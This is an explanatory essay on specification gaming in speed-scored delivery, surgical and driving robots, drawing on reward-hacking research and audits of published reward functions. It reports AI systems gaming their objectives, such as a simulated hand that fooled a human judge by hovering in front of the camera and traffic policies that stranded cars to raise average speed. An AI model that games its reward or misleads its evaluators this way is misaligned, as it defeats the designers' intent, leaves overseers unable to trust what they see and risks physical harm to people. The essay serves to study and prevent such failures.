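# Specification gaming in robots scored on speed or efficiency, and the physical harm it can cause

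## What specification gaming is, and where robots get their speed targets

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective but misses its purpose. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI), but people also game specifications. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of a student who earns good marks on homework by copying a classmate. The teacher wanted the student to learn the material, but the marks depend only on right answers, which take less effort to copy.

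Many of the machine examples come from reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. At each step the program takes an action, and a formula called the reward function gives it points for what happens. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule it uses to choose each action, so that it collects more points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) illustrates this with a robot that moves an ultrasound probe over a patient to find a good view of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. The robot gains or loses points depending on the current image, and the points guide it toward the standard view.

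An ultrasound image is fairly easy to score, but it is harder to score whether a robot delivered a meal quickly without hurting or frightening anyone on the way. The true objective is everything the designers and the people affected want, including safety, whether or not anyone measures it. Designers usually have to use a proxy metric instead, which is a quantity they can measure, such as minutes per delivery. Anything people care about that the metric leaves out is a missing attribute, and a system that maximises the metric does not take it into account.

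A robot arm in the DeepMind article shows that a small omission in a task's description can be enough to cause specification gaming. Its designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one. The reward didn't require the red block to be right side up. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm worked properly and the fault lay in the description of the task.

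### Early history

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. One of the five is reward hacking. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and a robot that earns points for cleaning up mess can make more of it. The paper links part of the problem to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure which tracks success in ordinary conditions stops doing so once it becomes the target. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but if the robot earns points for using bleach, it can score by pouring bleach down the drain.

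In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues describe the cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They classify this as a "negative side effect" rather than reward hacking. In their scheme, reward hacking occurs when the objective has an easy solution that perverts the designer's intent, while side effects occur when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the surroundings. Under such an objective, even a tiny gain on the task can justify major damage elsewhere.

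A robot that hurts somebody to save time is more like the robot that knocks over a vase than the one that closes its eyes. Because it does deliver the meal, whether "gaming" is the right word depends on what the intended outcome includes. If the designers wanted the meal delivered without anyone being hurt, a fast delivery that injures a pedestrian satisfies the formula without achieving that outcome, and the 2020 definition covers it. The older label, "negative side effect", is still a useful reminder that a robot can cause this harm without doing anything clever, if its objective gives no weight to the injury.

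By 2020 the DeepMind group had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the human judge believed it had grasped the object. None of the robots in the group's article injured anyone. The group's main warning was that errors in the objective can matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

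### A delivery robot and a surgical robot

In the two cases below, the danger is an unsafe shortcut, an action that improves the speed score but raises the risk of physical harm.

The first is a wheeled robot that carries meals along the pavement and scores better the sooner it arrives. Machines of this type are already common. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the American company's annual report for 2025, counts more than 2,000 of them in its fleet. Starship Technologies' *autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) gives a fleet of more than 3,000 and over 125,000 road crossings a day. If only minutes count, several things raise the score:

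- crossing on a red signal when the road looks clear;
- passing close to a pedestrian at full speed, where a careful person would slow down;
- rolling over the mouth of a driveway without stopping to check it.

At Starship's volume, a shortcut that a robot took at one crossing in 100,000 would still happen more than once a day.

The second case is a surgical robot that performs part of an operation by itself and scores better the sooner it finishes. *LapGym* (2023), a suite of 12 simulated tasks for training robots in keyhole surgery, describes what can go wrong when removing a gallbladder. The surgeon has to cut the connective tissue between the gallbladder and the liver without cutting either organ, and mistakes are generally irreversible. A damaged gallbladder leaks bile into the abdomen, with a risk of infection, while a damaged liver bleeds, which obscures the view and prolongs the operation.

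The robot could save time by cutting without first checking which structure lies under the instrument, or by pulling harder on the tissue to bring the target into view sooner. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024) covers this pulling manoeuvre, called tissue retraction, and notes that it must put the tissue under tension "without ripping tissue apart".

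A time score reflects some of these injuries. Bleeding from the liver slows the operation down, so the robot would lose points for it. An infection that appears days later doesn't affect the score, because the clock stopped when the operation ended. Similarly, a collision that halts the delivery robot ruins its time, but a near miss that sends a pedestrian stumbling into the road does not.

All of these shortcuts are hypothetical examples of what a score based only on time would favour.

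### Four places where a speed target can enter

**The training reward.** The most direct route is to put speed into the formula that trains the policy. Published surgical rewards show what such formulas look like. *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy* (2024) gives the one that trained a robot to suck up blood, where the simulation represents the blood as particles:

reward per step = particles removed + 5 if no blood remains − 0.02 × size of the tool movement

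The weights were chosen to balance efficiency and stable control. The penalty for one unit of tool movement is one-fiftieth of the reward for a particle of blood, so it discourages little besides unnecessary movement. The formula has no term for pressure on the tissue or for time. A designer who wanted shorter operations would have to add a penalty for each second or get the same effect indirectly.

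Other designers penalize some kinds of harm. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) rewards a simulated robot for bringing the needle to the entry mark, turning it along the right arc and completing the stitch, and penalizes it when the needle slides sideways inside the tissue. The total reward in *LapGym* is a weighted sum of features, with negative rewards for unwanted collisions, and users can change every weight. Whether a robot of this kind hurries in ways that harm the patient therefore depends on the weights people choose.

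Less is public about delivery robots. In its announcement of the Coco 2 robot, Coco Robotics (2026) says that the robot's AI practises on simulated streets before the robot leaves the warehouse, but does not disclose how that practice is scored.

**The planner's cost function.** Many robots use a planner instead of learning how to move. A planner is a program that repeatedly generates possible movements, scores each one with a cost function and carries out the one with the lowest score. Engineers write the cost function by hand and can include a penalty for slow movement.

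*CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) shows how a weight against lateness can change a robot's behaviour around people. The study tested seven navigation programs, each on 100 simulated popcorn deliveries along pavements with pedestrians. Two of the programs used a standard planner called Nav2, with weights that favoured forward speed so that deliveries would not time out. When a pedestrian appeared, the planner held its speed and swerved instead of braking. The version that navigated by GPS alone spoiled the food in 29% of its runs, which the paper attributes to the abrupt swerves. It does not claim that the swerves injured anyone.

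**Choosing which version to release.** Engineers usually have several versions of their software to choose from. If they choose by a score, its flaws affect the choice, even if no version optimised that score. Kim and colleagues propose profit per delivery run as such a score. A delivery that times out earns nothing, and the operator also refunds the $3.49 fee. The costs include an estimate for injuries to pedestrians.

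All seven programs lost money. NavDP lost the least, $15.75 per run, but it barely moved and delivered nothing on time. CANVAS had the best delivery record, with 70% of runs on time, and lost $28.40 per run. Kim and colleagues warn that a team looking only at profit would release a robot that stands still.

Their figures also give a rough idea of what happens when injury is left out of the score. With injuries included, CANVAS beats the version of Nav2 that uses a prebuilt map by $15.67 per run. Without the injury estimates, the gap shrinks to 73 cents, so two programs that differ by half in estimated harm to pedestrians look nearly equal. The estimates are crude because they rescale the cost of car injuries to the robot's weight, and a few collisions can change them a lot, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dollar amount.

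**The operator's business targets.** In Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), Valentin Naidja, Starship's senior vice president of revenue, says, "The whole game is, like, how many deliveries can you do per robot?" He was comparing year-round grocery delivery with campuses that empty in summer, so his remark is more about keeping robots in use than about making them faster. Serve Robotics expects its newest robots, which reach 11 miles per hour, to lower the cost of a delivery, partly by traveling faster. Coco Robotics claims that Coco 2 cuts delivery times by up to 50% because it can use bike lanes and roads where the law permits. Serve Robotics (2026) also reports that its fleet completes 99.8% of deliveries, but that figure doesn't measure what happens on the way.

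The robot does the optimising only in the first two routes; in the other two, people do it, and the robot runs whatever software they chose. The routes can connect, as when a manager asks for more deliveries per robot and an engineer responds by raising the planner's weight on forward speed. The robot then takes less care at every crossing to save time. A business target alone is not evidence that this has happened.

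### A test for specification gaming

To call an event specification gaming, one needs to establish a known metric, behaviour that raises it, and a conflict between that behaviour and what the designers intended. A video of a delivery robot crossing a road on red establishes the behaviour and very little else, because at least four explanations other than specification gaming would fit the same video.

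The robot may have mistaken the red signal for green. Amodei and colleagues distinguish between accidents caused by a wrong objective and accidents in which the objective is right but the system has learned from poor data or holds false beliefs. Misreading the signal would be an accident of the second kind, because the robot did not cross in order to save time, even though crossing did save time. Engineers could distinguish the two causes in a simulator by giving the robot a perfect reading of the signal and then varying the penalty for lateness. If it still crosses on red, and does so more often as the penalty rises, the metric is causing the behavior.

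When a robot causes harm, the cause may be a broken part. Serve Robotics fits its machines with a mechanical brake that stops them if the power, the electronics or the computer fails. If such a brake failed and a robot rolled into the road, that would not be specification gaming.

A person may have made the mistake, so an investigator would have to know who was in control. Serve's remote supervisors can help robots at crossings, and the company has an automatic brake for when a supervisor accidentally steers a robot toward a collision.

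Finally, the company may have chosen the risk. Coco 2 travels at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes, according to *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). If one of these robots hit a cyclist while driving at the speed its designers had set, others could criticise that choice of speed, but the case would fail the third part of the test because the robot was driving as its designers intended.

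The swerving planner in *CostNav* is close to that line. Its weights were deliberately set to favour forward speed, but its task was to deliver popcorn, and the swerves spilled it. It meets all three parts of the test, as a mild case in a simulator, and its weights were available for inspection. For a robot on a public pavement, the first part is often the hardest to establish, because a bystander can film the crossing but only the company can look up what the software was optimising.

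## Why a time or speed score can favour dangerous behaviour

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a proxy metric is safe to maximise only under very strict conditions. Choosing a better proxy than minutes per delivery may therefore not stop a delivery robot from crossing on red.

### Which proxies are immune to gaming

Their definition compares two reward functions, the proxy and the true one. Each of them gives every policy an average total score, J. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies, A and B, for which

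J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) but J_true(B) < J_true(A)

A proxy score is hackable, relative to the real outcome it stands for, if switching from some policy A to another policy B would raise the score but make the outcome worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a higher proxy score never means a worse outcome. Minutes per delivery is a hackable measure because a robot that doesn't wait for the green light delivers faster than one that does, but is more likely to cause a collision.

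Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the designer forgets the kitchen, the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom. This is harmless, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

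Wrong weights can cause the same harm as omissions. Suppose the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The robot scores 2 for the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen, but the owner prefers the kitchen. If the kitchen were worth 2 to the owner, equal weights would be safe. As a rough guide, the details a designer leaves out should together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes. A delivery score that includes time but leaves out injuries falls far short of that standard.

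Even the otherwise harmless omission of the kitchen from the proxy becomes harmful once the robot can vary its behaviour at random. A robot that cleans only the attic every day scores 1 a day. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on nine days out of ten scores 0.9, even though it gives the owner an average of 1.9 clean rooms a day instead of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Across all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions partly at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies in the same order. Neither exception helps a designer much, because a robot learns nothing from a constant score, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly already includes everything the designer was trying to leave out.

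A policy's score is a weighted sum. It multiplies how often the policy leads to each action in each situation by the points for that action there, then adds the results. Unless the proxy's points are just a rescaling of the true reward's, some small change in the robot's behaviour will raise one score and lower the other. This remains true when considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, because both sets still leave room for such a change.

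The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as five versions of a robot's software. For a finite list there is always some proxy that is informative, differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small technical condition that the original proof had overlooked.) A company choosing between five versions could therefore find a safe simplified score in principle, but this result does not identify which score is safe, and minutes per delivery may well not be.

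All of this shows that gaming is possible, but not that it is likely. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if they differ only slightly and training would almost never find them. The definition also covers policies that the proxy ranks too low, including some that nobody would worry about. A dishwashing robot might have a policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change, and the proxy would undervalue it, but the robot is very unlikely to stumble on it. Skalse and colleagues concede that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and add that designers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. Only experiments with trained systems can show how often it happens.

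### What happens to a missing attribute

The theorem does not measure how bad the outcome can get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies that question for scores that leave something out. In its model, the world has a list of attributes and people want more of each, but the robot's score includes only some of them. Physical limits prevent the robot from increasing everything forever, so at some point more of one attribute requires less of another.

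Their first theorem is that when a robot keeps improving its score until it settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if any of a missing attribute were left, the robot could trade a little of it for a little more of something the score counts. That would raise its score, so it would not yet have finished optimising.

For the delivery robot, one missing attribute might be the clearance it leaves around pedestrians. If passing 10 centimetres closer saves a tenth of a second, a robot scored only on time will do so, and will keep reducing the clearance as long as that saves time. For the surgical robot, the missing attribute might be the time spent checking which structure lies under the instrument.

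Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this first result is not necessarily harmful, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their second theorem shows when the outcome must become bad. Roughly, the trade-offs have to get worse as the robot goes on, because each further gain is worth less to people or requires giving up more of something else, and at least one missing attribute has to be able to fall far enough to do damage. Under those conditions, people end up worse off than any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall low enough.

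In one simulated recommendation system, the score covers two of the four things its designers care about. True value rises at first, levels off, and then falls while the score keeps climbing. The same could plausibly happen with a delivery robot. The first minutes it saves may come from better routes, which harm nobody. Once it has found the best routes, it has to save time in other ways, such as waiting less at crossings. A designer who looked only at the early results would see speed and safety rising together and might trust the score too much.

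How far this applies to real robots depends on how hard they optimise. The theorems describe optimising a fixed score to the limit, but a real delivery robot has a top speed, a limited training budget and engineers who can change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two interventions help in their model. If the robot can keep the attributes missing from the score unchanged, a higher score means a better outcome. If people can update the score often enough, they can keep improving the outcome, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. Both are harder to do on a pavement, where someone first has to notice what the score is missing.

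### A worked example: crossing on red

Suppose a delivery robot loses 0.01 points for every second a delivery takes. It reaches a crossing just as the light turns red, and the road looks clear. Crossing now saves 40 seconds, or 0.4 points.

The designer has not ignored safety, and a collision costs the robot 100 points in total. That total includes the penalty itself and whatever the robot would have earned by finishing the delivery. If p is the chance of a collision, crossing on red raises the expected score whenever

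0.4 − 100p > 0

so the robot gains by crossing whenever the risk is below 0.4/100, or 1 in 250.

A threshold of 1 in 250 is lax. A fleet with Starship's 125,000 crossings a day would have almost 500 collisions a day if every crossing carried a risk just under that threshold, but about one every eight days if the risk were 1 in a million. To stop the robot from crossing whenever the risk is above 1 in a million, the designer would have to set the collision penalty at 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 400,000 points.

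The robot's choices depend on the ratio of the collision penalty to the time penalty, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves them unchanged. If each second of delay loses 0.01 points, a collision penalty of 100 points equals 10,000 seconds of delay, or a little under three hours. A penalty of 400,000 points equals about 15 months of delay. A designer who picks 100 because it looks much bigger than 0.01 has made hitting somebody about as bad as being nearly three hours late, which few designers would say they intended.

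The numbers are invented, but researchers do use rewards of this shape. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) describes a simulated human pedestrian who learns to cross a road. The pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the other side, minus half a point for each second taken, and loses 40 for colliding with a vehicle. Say that stepping out now means arriving after 10 seconds, and waiting for a gap means arriving after 20. The early arrival is worth 35 points and the late one 30. If a collision also ends the trip, the pedestrian stands to lose 75 points in order to gain 5, and scores better on average by stepping out whenever the risk is below 1 in 15. (This leaves out some smaller terms, such as points for forward movement.)

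The red-light calculation also assumes that the robot has the right value of p. A robot that practises in a simulator learns the simulator's risks. If simulated drivers always brake in time, crossing on red looks safe, and even a penalty of 400,000 points will not discourage it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result about this kind of error that is similar to the theorem about rewards. When a robot has a wide enough range of policies, almost any inaccurate model of the world will rank some pair of them in the wrong order, even if the reward function is perfect. The reward theorem's safe exception for finite lists of policies does not apply in general to inaccurate world models.

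In a variation of this example, the robot crosses on red in front of a bus. The driver brakes hard and misses the robot, but several standing passengers fall and are hurt. Because the robot touched nothing, it logs no collision and receives its 0.4 points.

A collision penalty doesn't help here, whether it is 100 points or 400,000, because it never applies. The passengers' injuries are a missing attribute. To count them, the designer would have to measure something new, such as hard braking by nearby vehicles. That measure would be another imperfect proxy, and would miss a pedestrian who steps back off the kerb and twists an ankle. Likewise, a larger penalty for cutting the wrong tissue doesn't change a surgical robot's score unless the system detects the cut.

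### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of arithmetic to reward functions from real research. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten described its learning problem completely, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could then test every reward function except one, from a paper whose task seemed to make collisions impossible.

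Knox and colleagues first compared how nine reward functions scored two cases. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Any sensible person would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

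Most of these rewards went wrong because they gave points for distance or speed along the way. One example is the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a 1-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Its total is 501 points, compared with 0 for a parked car. Rewarding each metre treats half a trip as half a success, even though a meal delivery that stops halfway has failed.

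Another reward, from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, penalises waiting much more directly. The car loses points whenever its speed differs from a target, so Knox and colleagues estimate that a parked car would score about −3,700 and a car that crashes halfway about +175. The car also loses 50 points for running out of time, the same as for a collision. It loses only 10 for running a red light, although doing so also ends the trip, so the car misses the 100 points for arriving.

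A car trained on any of these nine reward functions still has a reason to avoid crashing, because by Knox and colleagues' estimates they all score a successful trip above a crash. In many cases, though, most of that reason is the reward the car would have earned on the rest of the trip. Under the CARLA reward, crashing at the halfway point forfeits about 500 points of further progress, and crashing 10 metres from the destination forfeits about 10. This loss shrinks as the car nears its destination, even if the crash would injure people just as badly.

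### How much risk a reward function accepts

Two of the nine reward functions passed the first test, so Knox and colleagues gave them a harder one. They calculated the indifference point, which is the success rate at which a reward function gives driving and staying parked equal value.

Let G be the total reward for a trip, and suppose a car that sets out succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked have equal value when

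G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Take the reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing intersections. The car gets 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second, which comes to 0.05 a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that the parked car waits for the full time limit of 20 seconds. The totals are then:

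- success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- parked: −1

The break-even success rate is p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 83.5%. Above that rate, driving earns a higher average reward than staying put, even though up to about one attempt in six ends in a crash.

A success rate means little without knowing how long each trip is, so Knox and colleagues convert it into kilometres per collision. For each crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips. Each of those covers the full distance, and the crash covers half of it, so

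km per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length in km

The intersection crossing is about 0.02 km long. With p at 0.835, the formula gives 5.6 trip lengths, or 0.11 km, so one collision every 110 metres is acceptable under the reward function. This is because each second of delay loses 0.05 points, which makes the 10-point collision penalty equal to 200 seconds of delay. The penalty is far more lenient than in the invented red-light example, where a collision was equal to 10,000 seconds.

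The strictest of the nine reward functions, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, allows one collision per kilometre. That is 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplied it by 37 to account for alcohol.

The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator counts as collisions. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some of the speeds and trip lengths, and they left out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. But these uncertainties would have to be enormous to close a 2,000-fold gap. The more important limitation is that the audit covers formulas in research papers. It provides no evidence about the objectives in commercial self-driving cars, and it does not record how the trained cars behaved.

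### The objection that large penalties stop a robot from moving

Researchers have a practical reason for keeping collision penalties low. A robot crashes a lot at the start of its training. If it loses 400,000 points for each crash, it will soon learn to stay parked and will get no practice. A small penalty lets it make mistakes and learn from them.

Knox and colleagues discuss this objection themselves, and I think their answer is mostly convincing.

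If a large crash penalty teaches a robot that crashes often not to drive, the penalty is working as intended, because the robot isn't ready to drive. The robot still needs a safe way to improve. Engineers could start its training from a policy that already drives fairly well. They could also begin with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the robot improves.

They also point out a flaw in keeping the penalty low permanently. Whether a penalty deters a robot from moving depends on how well the robot drives. A penalty low enough to keep an unskilled robot moving will be too low for a skilled one, which could drive safely and still earn plenty of reward under a much larger penalty.

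Knox and colleagues leave testing these remedies to future work. Their reply shows that penalties do not logically have to be low, but it does not show how well a robot would learn under realistic ones. A designer could also use a constraint that caps the expected harm, instead of a penalty that lets the robot trade harm for speed.

If designers do keep a collision penalty, they need a way to set it. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that lets agencies weigh small changes in the risk of death against other costs. In the red-light example, if one point is a dollar, the robot's time is worth $36 an hour and the original collision penalty is only $100. At $11.6 million per death, saving 40 seconds would justify crossing only if the risk of killing somebody were below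 1 in 29 million. Counting injuries and damage would lower the acceptable risk further. This method makes a bad trade-off between time and safety easy to spot, but designers can still forget to count the passengers on the bus.

### How designers choose the weights

Knox and colleagues asked the researchers how they had designed their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a function, trained a car on it, watched what the car did, adjusted the function's weights and tried again until they were satisfied.

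Adjusting the scoring formula by trial and error catches the most obvious mistakes. If a car drives in circles to collect points for progress, somebody will notice and change the formula. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and they suspect this is why.

Adjusting the score's weights by trial and error is much worse at catching rare harm than common harm. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to cross on red whenever the risk of a collision is around 1 in 1,000. It has about a 90% chance of completing 100 such crossings without a collision, in which case its designer would see only a quick robot. The weights may also suit only the streets, learning algorithm and length of training that the designer used. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final version for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time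 to find a shortcut that never appeared in the trials.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observed that designers check a reward function against the situations they have in mind, and that the same function can produce bad behaviour in situations they didn't think of. They proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and act cautiously in unfamiliar conditions.

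Testing only the situations that look difficult is also unreliable. In simulations from *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a fault in the reward that made the car crash. Such environments were rated as easy by standard measures of difficulty. A delivery company that tested its robots mainly in dense crowds could miss a fault that appears on a quiet street, where the road is clear and crossing on red saves time.

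Designers often add points for behaviour that usually helps, a practice known as reward shaping, which makes the formula harder to judge. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. One of them penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Points for forward speed carry a similar risk for a delivery robot, because the customer wants the meal to arrive soon and speed is only one way to achieve that. Some methods of reward shaping are mathematically guaranteed to be safe, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely had such a guarantee.

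### Later checks, and rewards for robots among pedestrians

The audit has not led to a standard test. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks. It describes some of those checks as impractical, because nobody can check by hand whether a formula encourages bad behaviour in every road situation.

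Researchers have started to automate parts of checking reward functions. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) turns a reward function into a diagram of states and transitions, which a program can search for faults before training begins. One check is whether other rewards can make up for a loss of safety, as happens when points for distance outweigh the penalty for a crash. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how closely a reward function agrees with a person's own ranking of outcomes. It warns that the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe. Neither method can detect a harm that is missing from both the designers' model and the outcomes people ranked.

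There appears to be no published audit like Knox and colleagues' for robots that move among pedestrians. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares more than 100 studies that use deep reinforcement learning and criticises the field for lacking standard social measures and consistent evaluation. But many papers in the field print their reward functions, so anyone can apply Knox and colleagues' arithmetic to them. Examples include *COLSON* (2025), *RUMOR* (2024), *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) and *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026).

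| Reward function | Arriving | Hitting a person | Each metre of progress | Compared with staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COLSON* | +1 | −0.25 | none | Setting out scores higher if more than 1 trip in 5 succeeds |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* | +1 | −0.5 | small bonus, left out here | Setting out scores higher if more than 1 trip in 3 succeeds |
| *RUMOR* | +15 | −15 | +2.5 | A crash halfway scores higher on trips over 12 metres |
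| *H2INT* | +10 | −20 | +4 | A crash halfway scores higher on trips over about 10 metres |

These results assume that a collision ends the trip, and they leave out discounting and the small penalties for coming too close to someone. With those simplifications, all four reward functions favour setting out even at collision rates far higher than anyone would tolerate on a pavement. *COLSON*'s would do so even with almost four collisions for every arrival.

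The penalties for coming too close also have a gap. *COLSON* and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* apply them only within 20 centimetres of a person, and *H2INT* only within 25. A robot could pass 30 centimetres from an elderly pedestrian at full speed without being penalised. If the pedestrian stumbled, the stumble would be an attribute missing from the score, like the falls on the bus.

Other rewards explicitly penalise lateness. The one in *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) subtracts 10 points for each time step, 50 for a slow collision and 150 for a fast one. Penalising fast collisions more heavily is sensible, but the penalty for one still only equals the penalty for 15 time steps. The reward also subtracts 1,500 points when either of two conditions ends a training run early, so this comparison holds only for collisions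 that don't trigger either condition.

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) penalises collisions according to the robot's responsibility for them. An "active" collision with a pedestrian has the largest penalty, running out of time has a smaller one, and a "passive" collision, for which the robot is not wholly to blame, has the smallest. A robot about to miss its deadline would therefore score better if the trip ended in a passive collision. The distinction is a sensible way to assign blame, but a person who trips over the robot may be hurt just as badly in either kind of collision.

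A small robot at walking pace usually does less harm than a car, so its designers can reasonably accept more contact. These reward formulas are also starting points for research. *HEIGHT* (2024), whose reward includes a small penalty for every time step, notes that users can change the weights if their priorities change. The risk is that someone reuses such a formula in a heavier or faster machine without changing the weights.

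## Experiments in simulation and on laboratory robots

Experiments can test whether training on a particular task will find a bad policy with a high score, which the theorem on hackable proxies does not establish. Researchers run most of these experiments in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and they can calculate the true reward alongside the proxy.

The experiments below measured delay, rough movement or failure at the task, not injury to people, and none tested a delivery or surgical robot. The closest examples to a speed target are a traffic simulation that rewards average speed and two simulated walking machines that are rewarded for moving forward fast.

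### Cars that stopped to raise the average speed

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied how reward hacking changes as the learning system becomes more capable. In one of their tasks, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy motorway. A learned policy sets the acceleration of some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes without much acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with a measure that seems nearly equivalent, the average speed of all the cars.

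Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped cars on the ramp and left them there. The motorway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for them, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Some invented numbers show how the two measures come apart. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 drive at 23 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 25, and the average is

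20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8 metres per second

so stopping raises the score. Over one kilometre, each of the 20 drivers saves about 3.5 seconds. But once the stopped car has waited for a little under two minutes, the average journey is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps getting longer. The average speed stays at 23.8 however long the car waits. A company that judged its delivery robots by the fleet's average speed would have the same problem with a robot stranded on a crossing.

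Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings and trained policies of different sizes on them. With five of the nine, larger policies earned less of the true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain policy size because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
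|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
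| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

At least one of the five cases, the insulin task, involved higher costs rather than physical harm. Its true reward was the expected cost to a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment, and its proxy was medical risk. The larger policies gave more insulin and lowered the risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar, but they count as a failure because the treatment cost more.

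In the traffic task, the measured harm is delay. A car stopped at the end of a ramp might also be hit from behind, but the simulator does not estimate that risk well because its simulated human drivers tend to brake whenever they get too close to the car in front.

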